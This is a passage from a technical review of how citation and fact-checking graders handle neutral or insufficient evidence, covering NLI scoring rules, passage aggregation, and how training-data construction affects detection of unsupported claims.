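AutoAIS is the same kind of 11-billion-parameter inference model that ALCE uses. Zhang and colleagues read the falling scores as a failure to recognise partial support, but low scores in the last two columns mean different things. A perfect grader for the support cut would give partial and unsupported pairs the same low score, so it would get 50% in the last column without making any mistakes. The middle column is worrying because a yes-or-no grader should separate full from partial support as cleanly as full from none, and every strong metric lost at least nine points there. Partly supporting evidence was therefore harder to reject than evidence that gave no support.

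The results for LLM judges are only of historical interest. The study tested only one, GPT-3.5, which did little better than guessing, and much stronger judges have since replaced it.

"Partial" also needs a tighter definition than it usually gets. The passage saying that Harrison was still in his twenties makes the whole claim more likely without stating his age, and careful annotators could disagree about whether that is partial support. *CoVer* (2026), a claim verification system, uses a more mechanical rule. It splits the claim into subclaims and labels the claim "partially supported" when some are supported and others are unsupported or refuted. That label only summarises several yes-or-no verdicts, which a developer could keep instead.

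Splitting claims makes it easier to find the unsupported part, but it hasn't reliably improved the overall verdict. *MiniCheck* tested splitting on its own benchmark, accepting a claim only if every part passed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the best MiniCheck model's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting also required two to four times as many checks.

### A scale for the whole citation

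Xu and colleagues, in *CiteEval*, reject the labels of natural language inference altogether as a measure of citation quality. In their example, a film script that supports a statement about inertia gets full marks, although a physics book would be a far better source. A citation that only partly supports a statement gets the lowest precision score, even if no retrieved passage supports it better. Some sentences also need no citation, such as one that repeats the user's question or does arithmetic on figures already given.

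The CiteBench benchmark measures citation quality more broadly. Annotators read 1,200 answers from four language models and all the retrieved passages. For each sentence that drew on those passages, they listed the citations they would add or delete, then rated the existing ones from 1 to 5. About 62% of the ratings were 5s and 10% were 1s. Agreement between annotators was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774 for the ratings.

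Older metrics matched these ratings poorly. For individual sentences, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.41 for AutoAIS and 0.45 for AttrScore's labels, assigned by GPT-4o. Giving an extrapolatory citation half a point instead of zero made almost no difference for sentences, but it lowered the correlation for whole answers from 0.22 to 0.13. Xu and colleagues' own metric, in which GPT-4o lists the necessary edits and then rates the citations, reached 0.73 for sentences and 0.67 for answers.

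This comparison gives the new metric an advantage, because GPT-4o works from the same rating guidelines as the annotators, and the researchers fitted part of the scoring formula to human ratings. It's good evidence that support and overall quality are different, but not that inference labels measure support badly. The annotators' edits suggest that most problems with the citations still concern support. They left about 68% of the citations unchanged. More than half of their changes added missing evidence or deleted a misleading citation, and about a fifth were for a more credible source.

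A single rating is a poor tool for catching neutral evidence. A 3 might mean that a second source is missing, that a good source sits next to a redundant one, or that the passage is on topic but proves nothing. A score between 0 and 1 from an ordinary grader doesn't necessarily measure the degree of support either. *MiniCheck* notes that most fact-checking models return scores near 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off slightly has little effect.

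### Does a third label train a better yes-or-no grader?

Even if users only need two labels, a grader might learn to separate supported claims from the rest better if its training data labels neutral and contradicted claims separately. *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting when language models make false statements, uses a similar idea. Its LLM judge first sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and the researchers then merge correct answers with abstentions. They argue that a judge with only two options is more likely to mistake an honest "I don't know" for an error.

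*HAD* comes close to testing this for source-checking. It trained one 14-billion-parameter model to classify the type of error, from its list of 11, and another on the same data to detect only whether there was an error. It then scored both on the yes-or-no question.

| Test set | Trained on 11 types | Trained on two labels |
|---|---|---|
| HADTest (their own) | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 82.3 | 82.2 |
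| HaluEval, general | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| FactCHD (factual questions) | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| FaithBench (summaries) | 51.9 | 57.7 |

(The scores are accuracy, except for F1 on FactCHD and balanced accuracy on FaithBench.) The model trained on detailed labels scored higher on four tasks and lower on three. It scored lower on both sets of summaries, which are the tasks most like citation checking because the grader compares a text with its source. This is weak evidence, because one model was trained with each kind of label and the detailed set had 11 labels instead of three, but it gives no reason to expect finer labels to help much.

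Results are more encouraging on a different task, finding what caused a speaker's emotion in a conversation. *They Are Not the Same* (2026) trains models for this task with a separate label for remarks that give context but didn't trigger the emotion. When their predictions were converted back to "cause" and "not a cause", these models matched and often beat models trained on two labels. Counting the contextual remarks as causes often made results worse. The result might also apply to grading evidence, because context that explains an emotion without causing it resembles a passage that is on topic without establishing the claim, but the analogy is only a rough one.

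*Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared already trained graders on three datasets, using 200 human-labelled responses or sentences from each. It merged AttrScore's two labels for claims the evidence doesn't support into one. The NLI model from *TRUE* did best on two datasets and *MiniCheck* on the third. Both give binary verdicts, but the graders also differ in size and training data, so AttrScore's labels may have had nothing to do with its lower scores.

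### What the choice can fix

It makes sense to use three or four classes for the gold labels and two for the grader's decisions. Gold labels that separate neutral from contradicting evidence let a developer calculate the false acceptance rate for neutral evidence directly, whatever the mix in the test set, even if the grader only answers yes or no. If annotators record only "unsupported", someone has to label the pairs again to recover the distinction.

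The developer must then publish the rule for converting its labels or scores back to two labels, as *TRUE* asks of anyone who uses a finer scheme. The rules in use differ a lot. For the perfect grader and its 100 claims, counting neutral claims as failures gives a score of 60%. Counting each as half a point, as AttrScore's relaxed scoring does, gives 75%. Leaving them out, as *From Articles to Premises* does with half-true claims, gives 86%, and counting them as passes gives 90%. With some NLI graders, the rule is a cut-off score. The grader in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, so mostly neutral claims score near zero, and whether they pass depends on where the developer sets the cut-off.

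Adding a "neutral" label can't teach a grader to recognise neutral evidence, though it can make the grader appear to recognise it. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models judge whether behaviour fits a country's social norms and answer yes, no or neutral. The paper points out that this task combines two decisions, whether the norm applies and, if it does, whether the behaviour conforms. Citation checking has the same structure, since a grader must decide whether the passage settles the claim and, if so, whether the passage supports or contradicts it.

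When the models had a specific rule to apply, defining the neutral option in the prompt raised the share of neutral cases they identified by 33 percentage points. But they still identified 66% with a control prompt that defined nothing, so part of the gain came from being allowed to answer "neither". When the models knew only the country, they identified 69% of the neutral cases with a four-option prompt, but they also labeled 59% of the yes-or-no cases neutral, and their accuracy on the yes-or-no cases fell to 36%. A citation grader that improved in this way would reject the guitarist passage and quite possibly the birthday passage too.

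## How the scoring of inference models turns neutral into support

Every NLI model has a neutral output, so in principle it can recognise evidence that neither supports nor contradicts a claim. But the model returns three probabilities, so the developer has to write a scoring rule that converts them into a single verdict on the citation. Some rules discard the neutral probability.

### From one pair to a verdict

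Scoring starts by pairing the claim with pieces of the source, because NLI models learn mostly from short texts and developers usually cut up long ones. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) checked summaries against news articles in this way. In one example, a model given the whole article at once put the probability that it entailed the summary at 0.91, although the article didn't support the last of the summary's three sentences. When the researchers paired single sentences instead, the model found no support for that last sentence. Across six datasets, the balanced accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI rose from 56.4% with full texts to 70.3% with single sentences.

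Pairing a claim with a single sentence can also hide good evidence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a model that compared "However, it was not implemented until 1998" with a claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The model labeled the pair neutral because only the preceding sentence identifies "it".

For each pair, the model computes three raw scores, $z_e$, $z_n$ and $z_c$, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

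$$p_e = \frac{e^{z_e}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_n}+e^{z_c}},$$

and likewise for $p_n$ and $p_c$. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so even a passage with no bearing on the claim gets a little entailment and a little contradiction. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn against reading the results as true probabilities, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text.

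The last step compares a score with a threshold, $T$. Schuster and colleagues tested three ways to get a yes or no:

- *Entailment threshold*: accept if $p_e > T$.
- *Contradiction threshold*: accept unless $p_c > T$.
- *Binary softmax*: leave out $z_n$, recompute the softmax from the other two scores, and accept if the new $p_e$ exceeds $T$.

Suppose a passage scores 0.0165 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.0135 for contradiction, and the threshold $T$ is 0.5. The entailment threshold rejects the citation. The contradiction threshold accepts it because the contradiction score is below 0.5. Binary softmax, which leaves out the neutral score, gives $0.0165/(0.0165+0.0135) = 0.55$ and also accepts it. With $T$ at 0.5, binary softmax accepts every pair in which entailment scores higher than contradiction, however small both scores are.

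Schuster and colleagues ran the three rules on DocNLI, a set of mostly news texts labelled "entail" or "not entail". The counts below follow from their precision and recall figures at $T = 0.5$.

| Rule | Accepted, per 100 entailed pairs | Other pairs accepted alongside them |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment threshold | 80 | 284 |
| Binary softmax | 95 | 397 |
| Contradiction threshold | 97 | 436 |

Binary softmax accepted 40% more wrong pairs and 19% more right pairs than the entailment threshold. Some of the wrong pairs may be mislabeled, because DocNLI created them by altering entailed texts, and an altered text can still agree with its source.

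Dropping neutral has the opposite effect when the score measures contradiction. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) looks for invented statements by comparing a language model's answer with other answers sampled from the same model. It calculates the probability of contradiction from $z_e$ and $z_c$ alone, so the pair above would score 0.45 for contradiction and look fairly suspicious. *OpenHalDet* (2026) reimplements the method with all three classes, which would give the same pair a score of 0.0135 and make it look almost safe. A citation grader therefore has to base acceptance on entailment as well as keep neutral in the softmax. *SelfCheckGPT* mainly used its scores to rank sentences, so it had no fixed cut-off that could misclassify a neutral sentence.

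### A verdict from the last 3%

Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues did use a fixed cut-off, and their study of scientific claims is the best illustration of what can go wrong. They tested 2,035 claims, of which 858 were supported, 152 contradicted and 1,025 had insufficient evidence. The search that picked five sentences per claim also gave each one a relevance score $R_i$, based 90% on similarity of meaning and 10% on shared words. The researchers weighted the NLI model's entailment and contradiction probabilities for each sentence, $p_{e,i}$ and $p_{c,i}$, by relevance and added them up:

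$$E = R_1 p_{e,1} + \dots + R_5 p_{e,5}, \qquad C = R_1 p_{c,1} + \dots + R_5 p_{c,5}.$$

Next, they normalised the two sums against each other:

$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{E}{E+C}, \qquad P_{\text{con}} = \frac{C}{E+C}.$$

The verdict is "Support" if $P_{\text{ent}}$ is at least 0.52, "Contradict" if $P_{\text{con}}$ is at least 0.52, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. Since $P_{\text{ent}}$ and $P_{\text{con}}$ add up to 1, "Not Enough Evidence" is possible only when $P_{\text{ent}}$ falls between 0.48 and 0.52. Five irrelevant sentences will therefore receive that verdict only if their leftover probabilities for entailment and contradiction are nearly equal.

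For one claim with insufficient evidence, neutral held 97% of the weighted probability, entailment about 1.65%, and contradiction about 1.35%. Entailment's share of the non-neutral probability, $P_{\text{ent}}$, was 0.551. This was above the 0.52 threshold, so the verdict was "Support". For another claim, which was supported, neutral held 96% and $P_{\text{ent}}$ was 0.517, so the verdict was "Not Enough Evidence".

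The researchers left neutral out on purpose. If one sentence strongly supports a claim and the other four are unrelated, the neutral probability of those four would swamp the good sentence. This is a real problem for any rule that adds sentences together, as two invented cases show (every $R_i$ is 1):

| Five sentences | Total entailment | Total neutral | Total contradiction | $P_{\text{ent}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
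| One supports, four are unrelated | 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| All five are unrelated | 0.055 | 4.90 | 0.045 | 0.55 |

Neutral has the largest total in the first row, so the verdict there is right only when neutral is left out. But leaving it out also gives the second row "Support". The entailment and contradiction totals add up to 1.04 in the first row and 0.10 in the second. That difference would have distinguished the two cases, but the division removes it.

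Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues also tried two rules that leave the model's neutral probability in place. Top-1 uses only the most relevant sentence, and Max-Evidence takes the highest entailment and the highest contradiction probability among the five sentences. They chose the weighted rule because it had the highest macro-F1 over supported and contradicted claims on the development set, at 0.724, compared with 0.645 for Max-Evidence and 0.571 for Top-1. That set had 108 supported claims, 58 contradicted claims and none with insufficient evidence. Every "Not Enough Evidence" verdict therefore counted as an error, which was bound to favor a rule that hardly ever gives this verdict. They used the same 166 claims to choose the threshold of 0.52 from a range of 0.50 to 0.90.

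On the final benchmark, the NLI model misclassified 978 of the 1,025 claims with insufficient evidence. It labelled 447 "Support" and 531 "Contradict", so it erred in both directions, slightly more often against the claim. If the task had been only to accept or reject citations, the 531 would have counted as correct rejections, and the model's false acceptance rate on these claims would have been 44%.

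Most of these errors probably come from the scoring rule. In 61.5% of the 978, or about 600 claims, neutral held over 90% of the weighted probability. If the five sentences were equally relevant, their entailment and contradiction probabilities would add up to less than 0.5, so no single sentence could have reached 0.5. Max-Evidence would then have answered "Not Enough Evidence" for all of these claims. This is a rough estimate because relevance varies. The other errors may come more from the model and its training.

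All the claims with insufficient evidence come from CliniFact, a collection of clinical research claims, and all the contradicted ones come from another collection, SciFact. The NLI model's accuracy was 74% on SciFact and 27% on CliniFact. The published figures imply that it correctly labelled about two-thirds of the supported claims in each dataset, which counts against the idea that it scored lower on CliniFact because it can't process clinical text.

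Three language models, all small enough to run on a laptop, judged the same claims from the same sentences.

| Grader | Macro-F1 | Supported claims accepted | Insufficient-evidence claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.32 | 68% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 63% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 74% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 82% | 17% |

The LLM judges did far better, but they were also tested under different conditions. They read all five sentences together and could answer "Not Enough Evidence", an answer the scoring rule almost never allowed the NLI model to give.

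The researchers tried combining the two kinds of grader with an agreement rule. A claim got "Support" or "Contradict" only if the NLI model and the LLM judge both gave that verdict, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. This lowered macro-F1 by 5.4 points for Qwen3, 4.7 for Llama and 4.0 for Mistral. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones. In at least three-quarters of the disagreements, the rule changed nothing because the LLM judge had already answered "Not Enough Evidence". In the rest, it mostly did harm. The rule made Mistral less lenient, raising the share of insufficient-evidence claims it recognised from 80% to 88%, but the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 82% to 62%.

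### The best of many passages

Many graders avoid dilution by taking a maximum. They split document $d$ into passages $d^{(1)}, \dots, d^{(K)}$ and accept claim $c$ if any passage passes, which Godbole and Jia write as

$$\mathcal{A}(d,c) = \max_{k}\, \mathcal{A}(d^{(k)},c).$$

The reasoning is sound, since a citation needs only one good passage. AlignScore, one of the metrics that struggled with partial support, takes a similar approach. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (word pieces), gives each sentence being checked the score of its best chunk, and averages those scores. In *SummaC*, taking the maximum over the article's sentences gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 62.8% for the mean.

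The trouble is that each extra passage is another chance to accept an unsupported claim by mistake. If the false acceptance rate is $\alpha$ per passage and errors are independent, the rate for the whole source is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

| Passages | False acceptance rate for the source, if 3% per passage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |

To keep the rate for 20 passages at 5%, a grader would need a rate of about 0.26% per passage.

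Real errors aren't independent. Passages from one source share names and wording, so a claim wrongly accepted on one passage may be wrongly accepted on others. Across 20 passages, the error rate would stay at 3% if the errors always coincided and reach 60% if they never did. The 46% is a prediction for independent errors, which fall between those extremes. Godbole and Jia found that chunking made one grader stricter, because some claims need facts from more than one chunk. That is compatible with the prediction, since splitting the birthday passage into sentences makes it harder to accept Harrison's age correctly, while splitting a long biography gives an invented detail more chances to pass. They also compared chunks with the whole document, which doesn't show how errors grow from one passage to twenty.

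Laban and colleagues noticed that the maximum is sensitive to outliers and trained a replacement. It sorts all the entailment scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins, and a small learned layer turns the counts into one score, so one high score among many low ones does not necessarily determine the result. Balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.4%, although it fell by almost six points on one of the six datasets.

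More passages can also make a grader less accurate even if it doesn't use a maximum. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge read up to eight retrieved passages together. When they replaced small collections of annotated evidence with full ones, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. For the Wikipedia claims, the drop was in those labelled "not enough information", probably because a larger collection contains more passages that resemble the claim without settling it, though some of the labels could also be wrong.

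### Rules that keep the neutral class

The simplest fix is to calculate the entailment probability across all three classes and apply a threshold to it. This doesn't need a separate neutral score, because $p_e$ must be small whenever $p_n$ is large. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving their trained grader different combinations of the three probabilities. With their best NLI model, the grader scored 74.4% using entailment alone and 74.0% using all three.

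The threshold still needs tuning on data that includes unsupported claims. Schuster and colleagues used 500 labelled DocNLI pairs, some entailed and some not, and found that a threshold of 0.95 worked best. At that threshold, the grader accepted 59% of entailed pairs instead of 80%, but F1 rose from 0.345 to 0.408 because it wrongly accepted fewer of the other pairs.

To choose among three verdicts, Schuster and colleagues take the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability over all the sentences. The larger of the two determines the verdict if it exceeds 0.5, and otherwise the verdict is neutral. One strong sentence can still be enough to support the claim, so this method deals with dilution without discarding neutral. In the case where neutral had a probability of 97%, even if all the entailment had come from one of five equally relevant sentences, that sentence's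 entailment probability would have been only about 8%, and the verdict would have been neutral.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) sets separate thresholds for the maximum entailment and contradiction scores. It splits a claim into conditions and marks each one as contradicted if the contradiction score is high enough, supported if only the entailment score is high enough, and missing otherwise. Neutral evidence therefore counts as no evidence. Contradiction takes precedence when both scores are high. This creates the opposite risk in a long source, where one sentence wrongly scored as contradicting could override strong support for a claim.

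Other rules subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. *FENICE* (2024) does this for each source sentence and keeps the highest result, so a contradiction elsewhere in the source has no effect. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* searches up to 31 chunks of different sizes and separately picks the chunk that most strongly entails the claim and the chunk that most strongly contradicts it. If one chunk entails the claim at 0.9 and another contradicts it at 0.8, and their other probabilities are negligible, *FENICE* would give about 0.9 and the second method about 0.1.

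Requiring positive evidence also loses some correct verdicts. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a program checked the LLM judge's answers and accepted "supported" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. With the small collections, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims. In 18 of those cases, the judge had seen the complete evidence and reached a definite verdict, but this check or a similar one overturned it.

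Neutral evidence can get lost again when a grader combines the scores of several claims into one score for the whole answer. *Decomposed Entailment* subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1 and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. It also flags any answer with a claim that scores zero or less. Suppose a mostly neutral claim scores 0.003 because entailment is slightly ahead of contradiction. If the answer has three other claims at 0.95, the result is 0.77 and the grader flags it, but with nine such claims the result falls to 0.47 and the answer passes. Schuster and colleagues also tried using the lowest entailment score in a summary instead of the average, so that one unsupported sentence is enough to fail it. Combined with a second reading of the strongest evidence, this did better than averaging on four of six datasets, though the overall gain was only 0.2 points.

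## What training examples teach about insufficient evidence

A scoring rule that keeps the neutral probability helps only if the model gets that probability right. Models learn to do so from training examples, and examples of insufficient evidence are awkward to collect. A supported claim comes with the sentences that support it, but a claim that nothing in Wikipedia settles comes with no sentences at all. Someone has to supply them. For the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, a dataset builder could use any of these:

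- A *placeholder*, which is an empty field or a fixed marker such as "no evidence".
- A *random passage*, perhaps about the port of Karachi.
- A *near-miss*, which a search ranks highly because it resembles the claim. The guitarist passage would do.
- A *non-rationale* sentence, which comes from the right document but doesn't settle the claim, like a line about the sitar in Harrison's biography.
- An *omission*, such as the birthday passage without the year of his birth.

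FEVER's training set has 35,639 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo and no evidence for any of them, so Thorne and colleagues had to choose sentences to pair with these claims. They tried a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page nearest to the claim. When they tested their best model on hand-picked evidence, training with random sentences gave higher accuracy than training with nearest-page sentences (88.0% against 80.8%). When they tested it on evidence retrieved by a search, random sentences gave lower accuracy (50.4% against 52.1%). The model trained on random sentences tended to label related but uninformative evidence as supporting or refuting the claim.

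*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, whose examples are closer to real bad citations. Annotators turned sentences that cite a scientific paper into claims, and other annotators checked whether the cited abstract supported them. For 516 of the 1,409 claims, the abstract neither supported nor refuted the claim, and the researchers trained on the sentences in it that were most similar to the claim. Other datasets define insufficient evidence less carefully. *SciFact-Open* (2022) labels every abstract "not enough info" unless someone has marked it as evidence. In some datasets, according to the survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), the label means that the evidence reports that the question is open, which is quite different from not addressing it.

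### Shortcuts in the wording

In NLI corpora, crowd workers write claims to go with existing evidence. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the claims alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the label in claims written by language models.

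The clues come from how people write under time pressure. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the neutral caption adds that she does it to provide for her family. Neutral captions tend to be longer, with more purposes, adjectives and superlatives. A model can therefore learn to associate embellishment with neutral claims. The Harrison claim isn't embellished, so this association doesn't help when the evidence leaves out his age.

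Word overlap is a more dangerous shortcut for citations. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed captions use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With equal numbers of each label, such a caption is entailed about 96% of the time, so a model that predicts entailment when all the words match will seldom be wrong in those cases. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test on which this shortcut fails. Every word of the claim appears in the evidence, but the claim doesn't always follow. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that models with ordinary training almost always answered "entailment" on HANS.

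*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines overlap as the share of the claim's words that also appear in the evidence:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|},$$

where $h$ is the set of words in the claim and $p$ the set in the evidence. The Harrison claim has 12 different words. The guitarist passage contains seven of them and the birthday passage eight. The extra word is "25", which in the birthday passage is the day of the month on which he was born. So overlap hardly separates the good source from the bad one, and what little difference there is comes from a coincidence.

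Larger models and longer training reduce the reliance on overlap, as *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found.

### Training on one kind of insufficiency and testing on another

Those studies looked mainly at claims and their wording, whereas Qiu, Han and Huang studied what models learn from how insufficient evidence is constructed in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026). Their protocol, NEI-CAP, records how each insufficient-evidence example was made. They made five versions of SciFact with comparable supported and refuted claims, changing only the evidence for the insufficient ones. Four versions used, respectively, placeholders, random passages, near-misses and non-rationale text from cited abstracts. The fifth, "position-biased", used non-rationale text from predictable places in a document. Each test set had 76 supported,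 40 refuted and 61 insufficient claims, and no claim appeared in both training and test data.

They then trained DeBERTa, a compact text classifier, on one version at a time and tested it on all five. The scores are F1 for the "not enough information" label, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited non-rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
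| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

Qiu and colleagues trained three classifiers, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, on placeholders, using five random seeds for each. All 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders but 0.000 on near-misses and cited text, the two harder sets that resembled real citations. The models scored zero on those sets because they never answered "not enough information."

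The 0.947 in the first row probably arose because DeBERTa had learned to label short evidence as insufficient. The published averages imply about 22 tokens for position-biased evidence, compared with about 265 for evidence that supports or refutes a claim and about 180 for random passages. Sensitivity to length would also explain an exception to the collapse, in which placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 90% of 114 insufficient examples that averaged 24 tokens and came from the same documents as the real evidence. Length can't be the full explanation, though, since RoBERTa recognised about half of these examples and SciBERT none.

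The same 114 examples show that a high score can be worthless. SciBERT and RoBERTa, trained on position-biased text, correctly labelled all of them insufficient. But when Qiu and colleagues paired the same claims with the real evidence, both models got fewer than 1% right.

Near-misses sometimes support a claim after all, so two annotators checked 250 candidates from the near-miss and cited sets, and judged 89% of them truly insufficient. After the researchers kept only the hard cases and separated training from test claims, 54 remained for testing. DeBERTa did as follows on those:

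| Trained on | Correctly "not enough information" | Wrongly "support" | Wrongly "refute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

The "support" column is the false acceptance rate for neutral evidence. It falls from 57% to 14% when near-misses replace random passages in training, with the model and labels unchanged. The random row matters most in practice because people have actually trained on random passages, whereas training only on placeholders is a deliberate extreme.

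Qiu and colleagues describe the placeholder failure as high-confidence misclassification, but the model's confidence was high only in ruling out "not enough information", which it gave an average probability of 1%. It split the rest almost evenly, with 54% for support and 45% for refute. A high entailment threshold might have stopped many of these acceptances, but perhaps many correct ones too, because the model was also poor at classifying supported and refuted claims. Even on the placeholder test, its F1 for those claims averaged only about 0.53. SciBERT, after the same training, split its errors 57% to 43% between support and refute. The inability to recognise insufficient evidence is therefore much better established than the lean towards support.

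Mixing the constructions helped. Recall on the 54 cases was 0.178 after training on the placeholder, random and position-biased sets together, 0.770 after training on the near-miss and cited sets together, and 0.915 after training on all five. The last figure may be partly due to the amount of data, since the researchers combined the separate sets.

### Fine-tuning can undo a good prompt

LLM judges have an initial advantage because they don't depend on one small dataset to learn what counts as insufficient evidence. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a prompt alone, then fine-tuned it on 831 examples, 294 of which were labeled insufficient. They varied only the evidence for those 294. The fine-tuned results are averages over five runs.

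| Qwen2.5-7B | F1, placeholders | F1, near-miss and cited | Recall, 54 hard cases | F1, refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Tuned on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Tuned on near-miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Tuned on all five | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

A few hundred placeholders reduced recall on the hard cases from 0.963 to 0.011. The mixture of all five constructions brought it back up to 0.856. With the same number of examples, that mixture did no better on the hard cases than near-miss and cited text.

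The prompted model's recall of 0.963 is somewhat inflated because it overused "not enough information," giving that answer for 45% of the claims in the five test sets when the correct share was about 35%. The extra answers came at the expense of "refute," which Qwen gave for 9% of claims when the correct share was 23%. Its share of "support" answers was slightly too high. Confusing refuted with insufficient does no harm if the task is only to accept or reject a citation, so the prompted model may be a better citation grader than its three-way scores suggest.

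Prompted models are not always good at recognizing insufficient evidence. *SIN-Bench* (2026) gave models evidence from scientific papers that mix text and figures. The models rejected clearly irrelevant evidence almost perfectly, but on near-misses the most accurate model, Gemini-2.5-pro, reached only 42%, while Gemini-3-pro reached 25% and GPT-5 reached 21%. Some of those near-misses were ambiguous rather than plainly insufficient, and newer models have replaced all three. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a public fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

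NEI-CAP's 54 test cases are enough to show that 0.691 beats 0.000 (the 95% upper bound for zero out of 54 is 0.066), but not that near-misses make better training data than cited text. Its human checks and most of its experiments cover only biomedical claims. The researchers found the same fall from 1.000 to 0.000 on FEVER, using simple word-count models, and on HoVer, a set of claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. For HoVer, they removed one of the necessary facts from the evidence. One trained model then gave a 98% probability of support to a claim about which competitions the rugby player Brett Herron's team plays in. However, nobody checked by hand that the remaining HoVer evidence was insufficient. Qwen is the only LLM judge they fine-tuned, because the answers of the other candidate, Llama-3.1-8B, changed too much with the order of the labels in the prompt.

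### Pairs that differ only in the evidence

If models learn whatever most easily separates the classes, one remedy is to train them on examples that are nearly identical except for the fact that matters. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) does this with Wikipedia edits. One edit raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius hybrids from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, and the new one refutes it. Annotators also avoided copying phrases from the evidence, so that word overlap would reveal less about the correct verdict. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases when the evidence changed in this way. Adding the paper's dataset, VitaminC, to the training data raised this to 86%.

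Most of that contrast is between support and refutation. Annotators used "not enough information" only when an edit made it impossible to write a contradiction, and about 14% of VitaminC's 488,904 pairs have that label. Some later work leaves the label out entirely. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) takes 5,227 contrastive pairs from VitaminC and discards that class, so its pairs teach a model to notice when a number has changed but not to notice when a number is missing.

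Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, tested how models respond to missing information. They took claims that three models had all judged correctly, deleted a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence, and asked crowd workers whether the rest was still enough. In 1,000 cases all three models kept their verdict, and people judged the evidence insufficient in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases all three switched to "not enough information", and people agreed in 972. When the models agreed, nearly all their mistakes were keeping a verdict after the evidence had become insufficient. The 43% isn't a false acceptance rate, because the researchers selected the cases by the models' answers and some of the verdicts the models kept were refutations.

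The models noticed the deletion of a necessary date 63% of the time, but the deletion of an adverb, such as "heavily" in "heavily revised", only 21% of the time. They did worse with deleted sentences than with deleted phrases. When the models agreed that HoVer evidence was still sufficient after a sentence was deleted, they were wrong in 156 of 200 cases.

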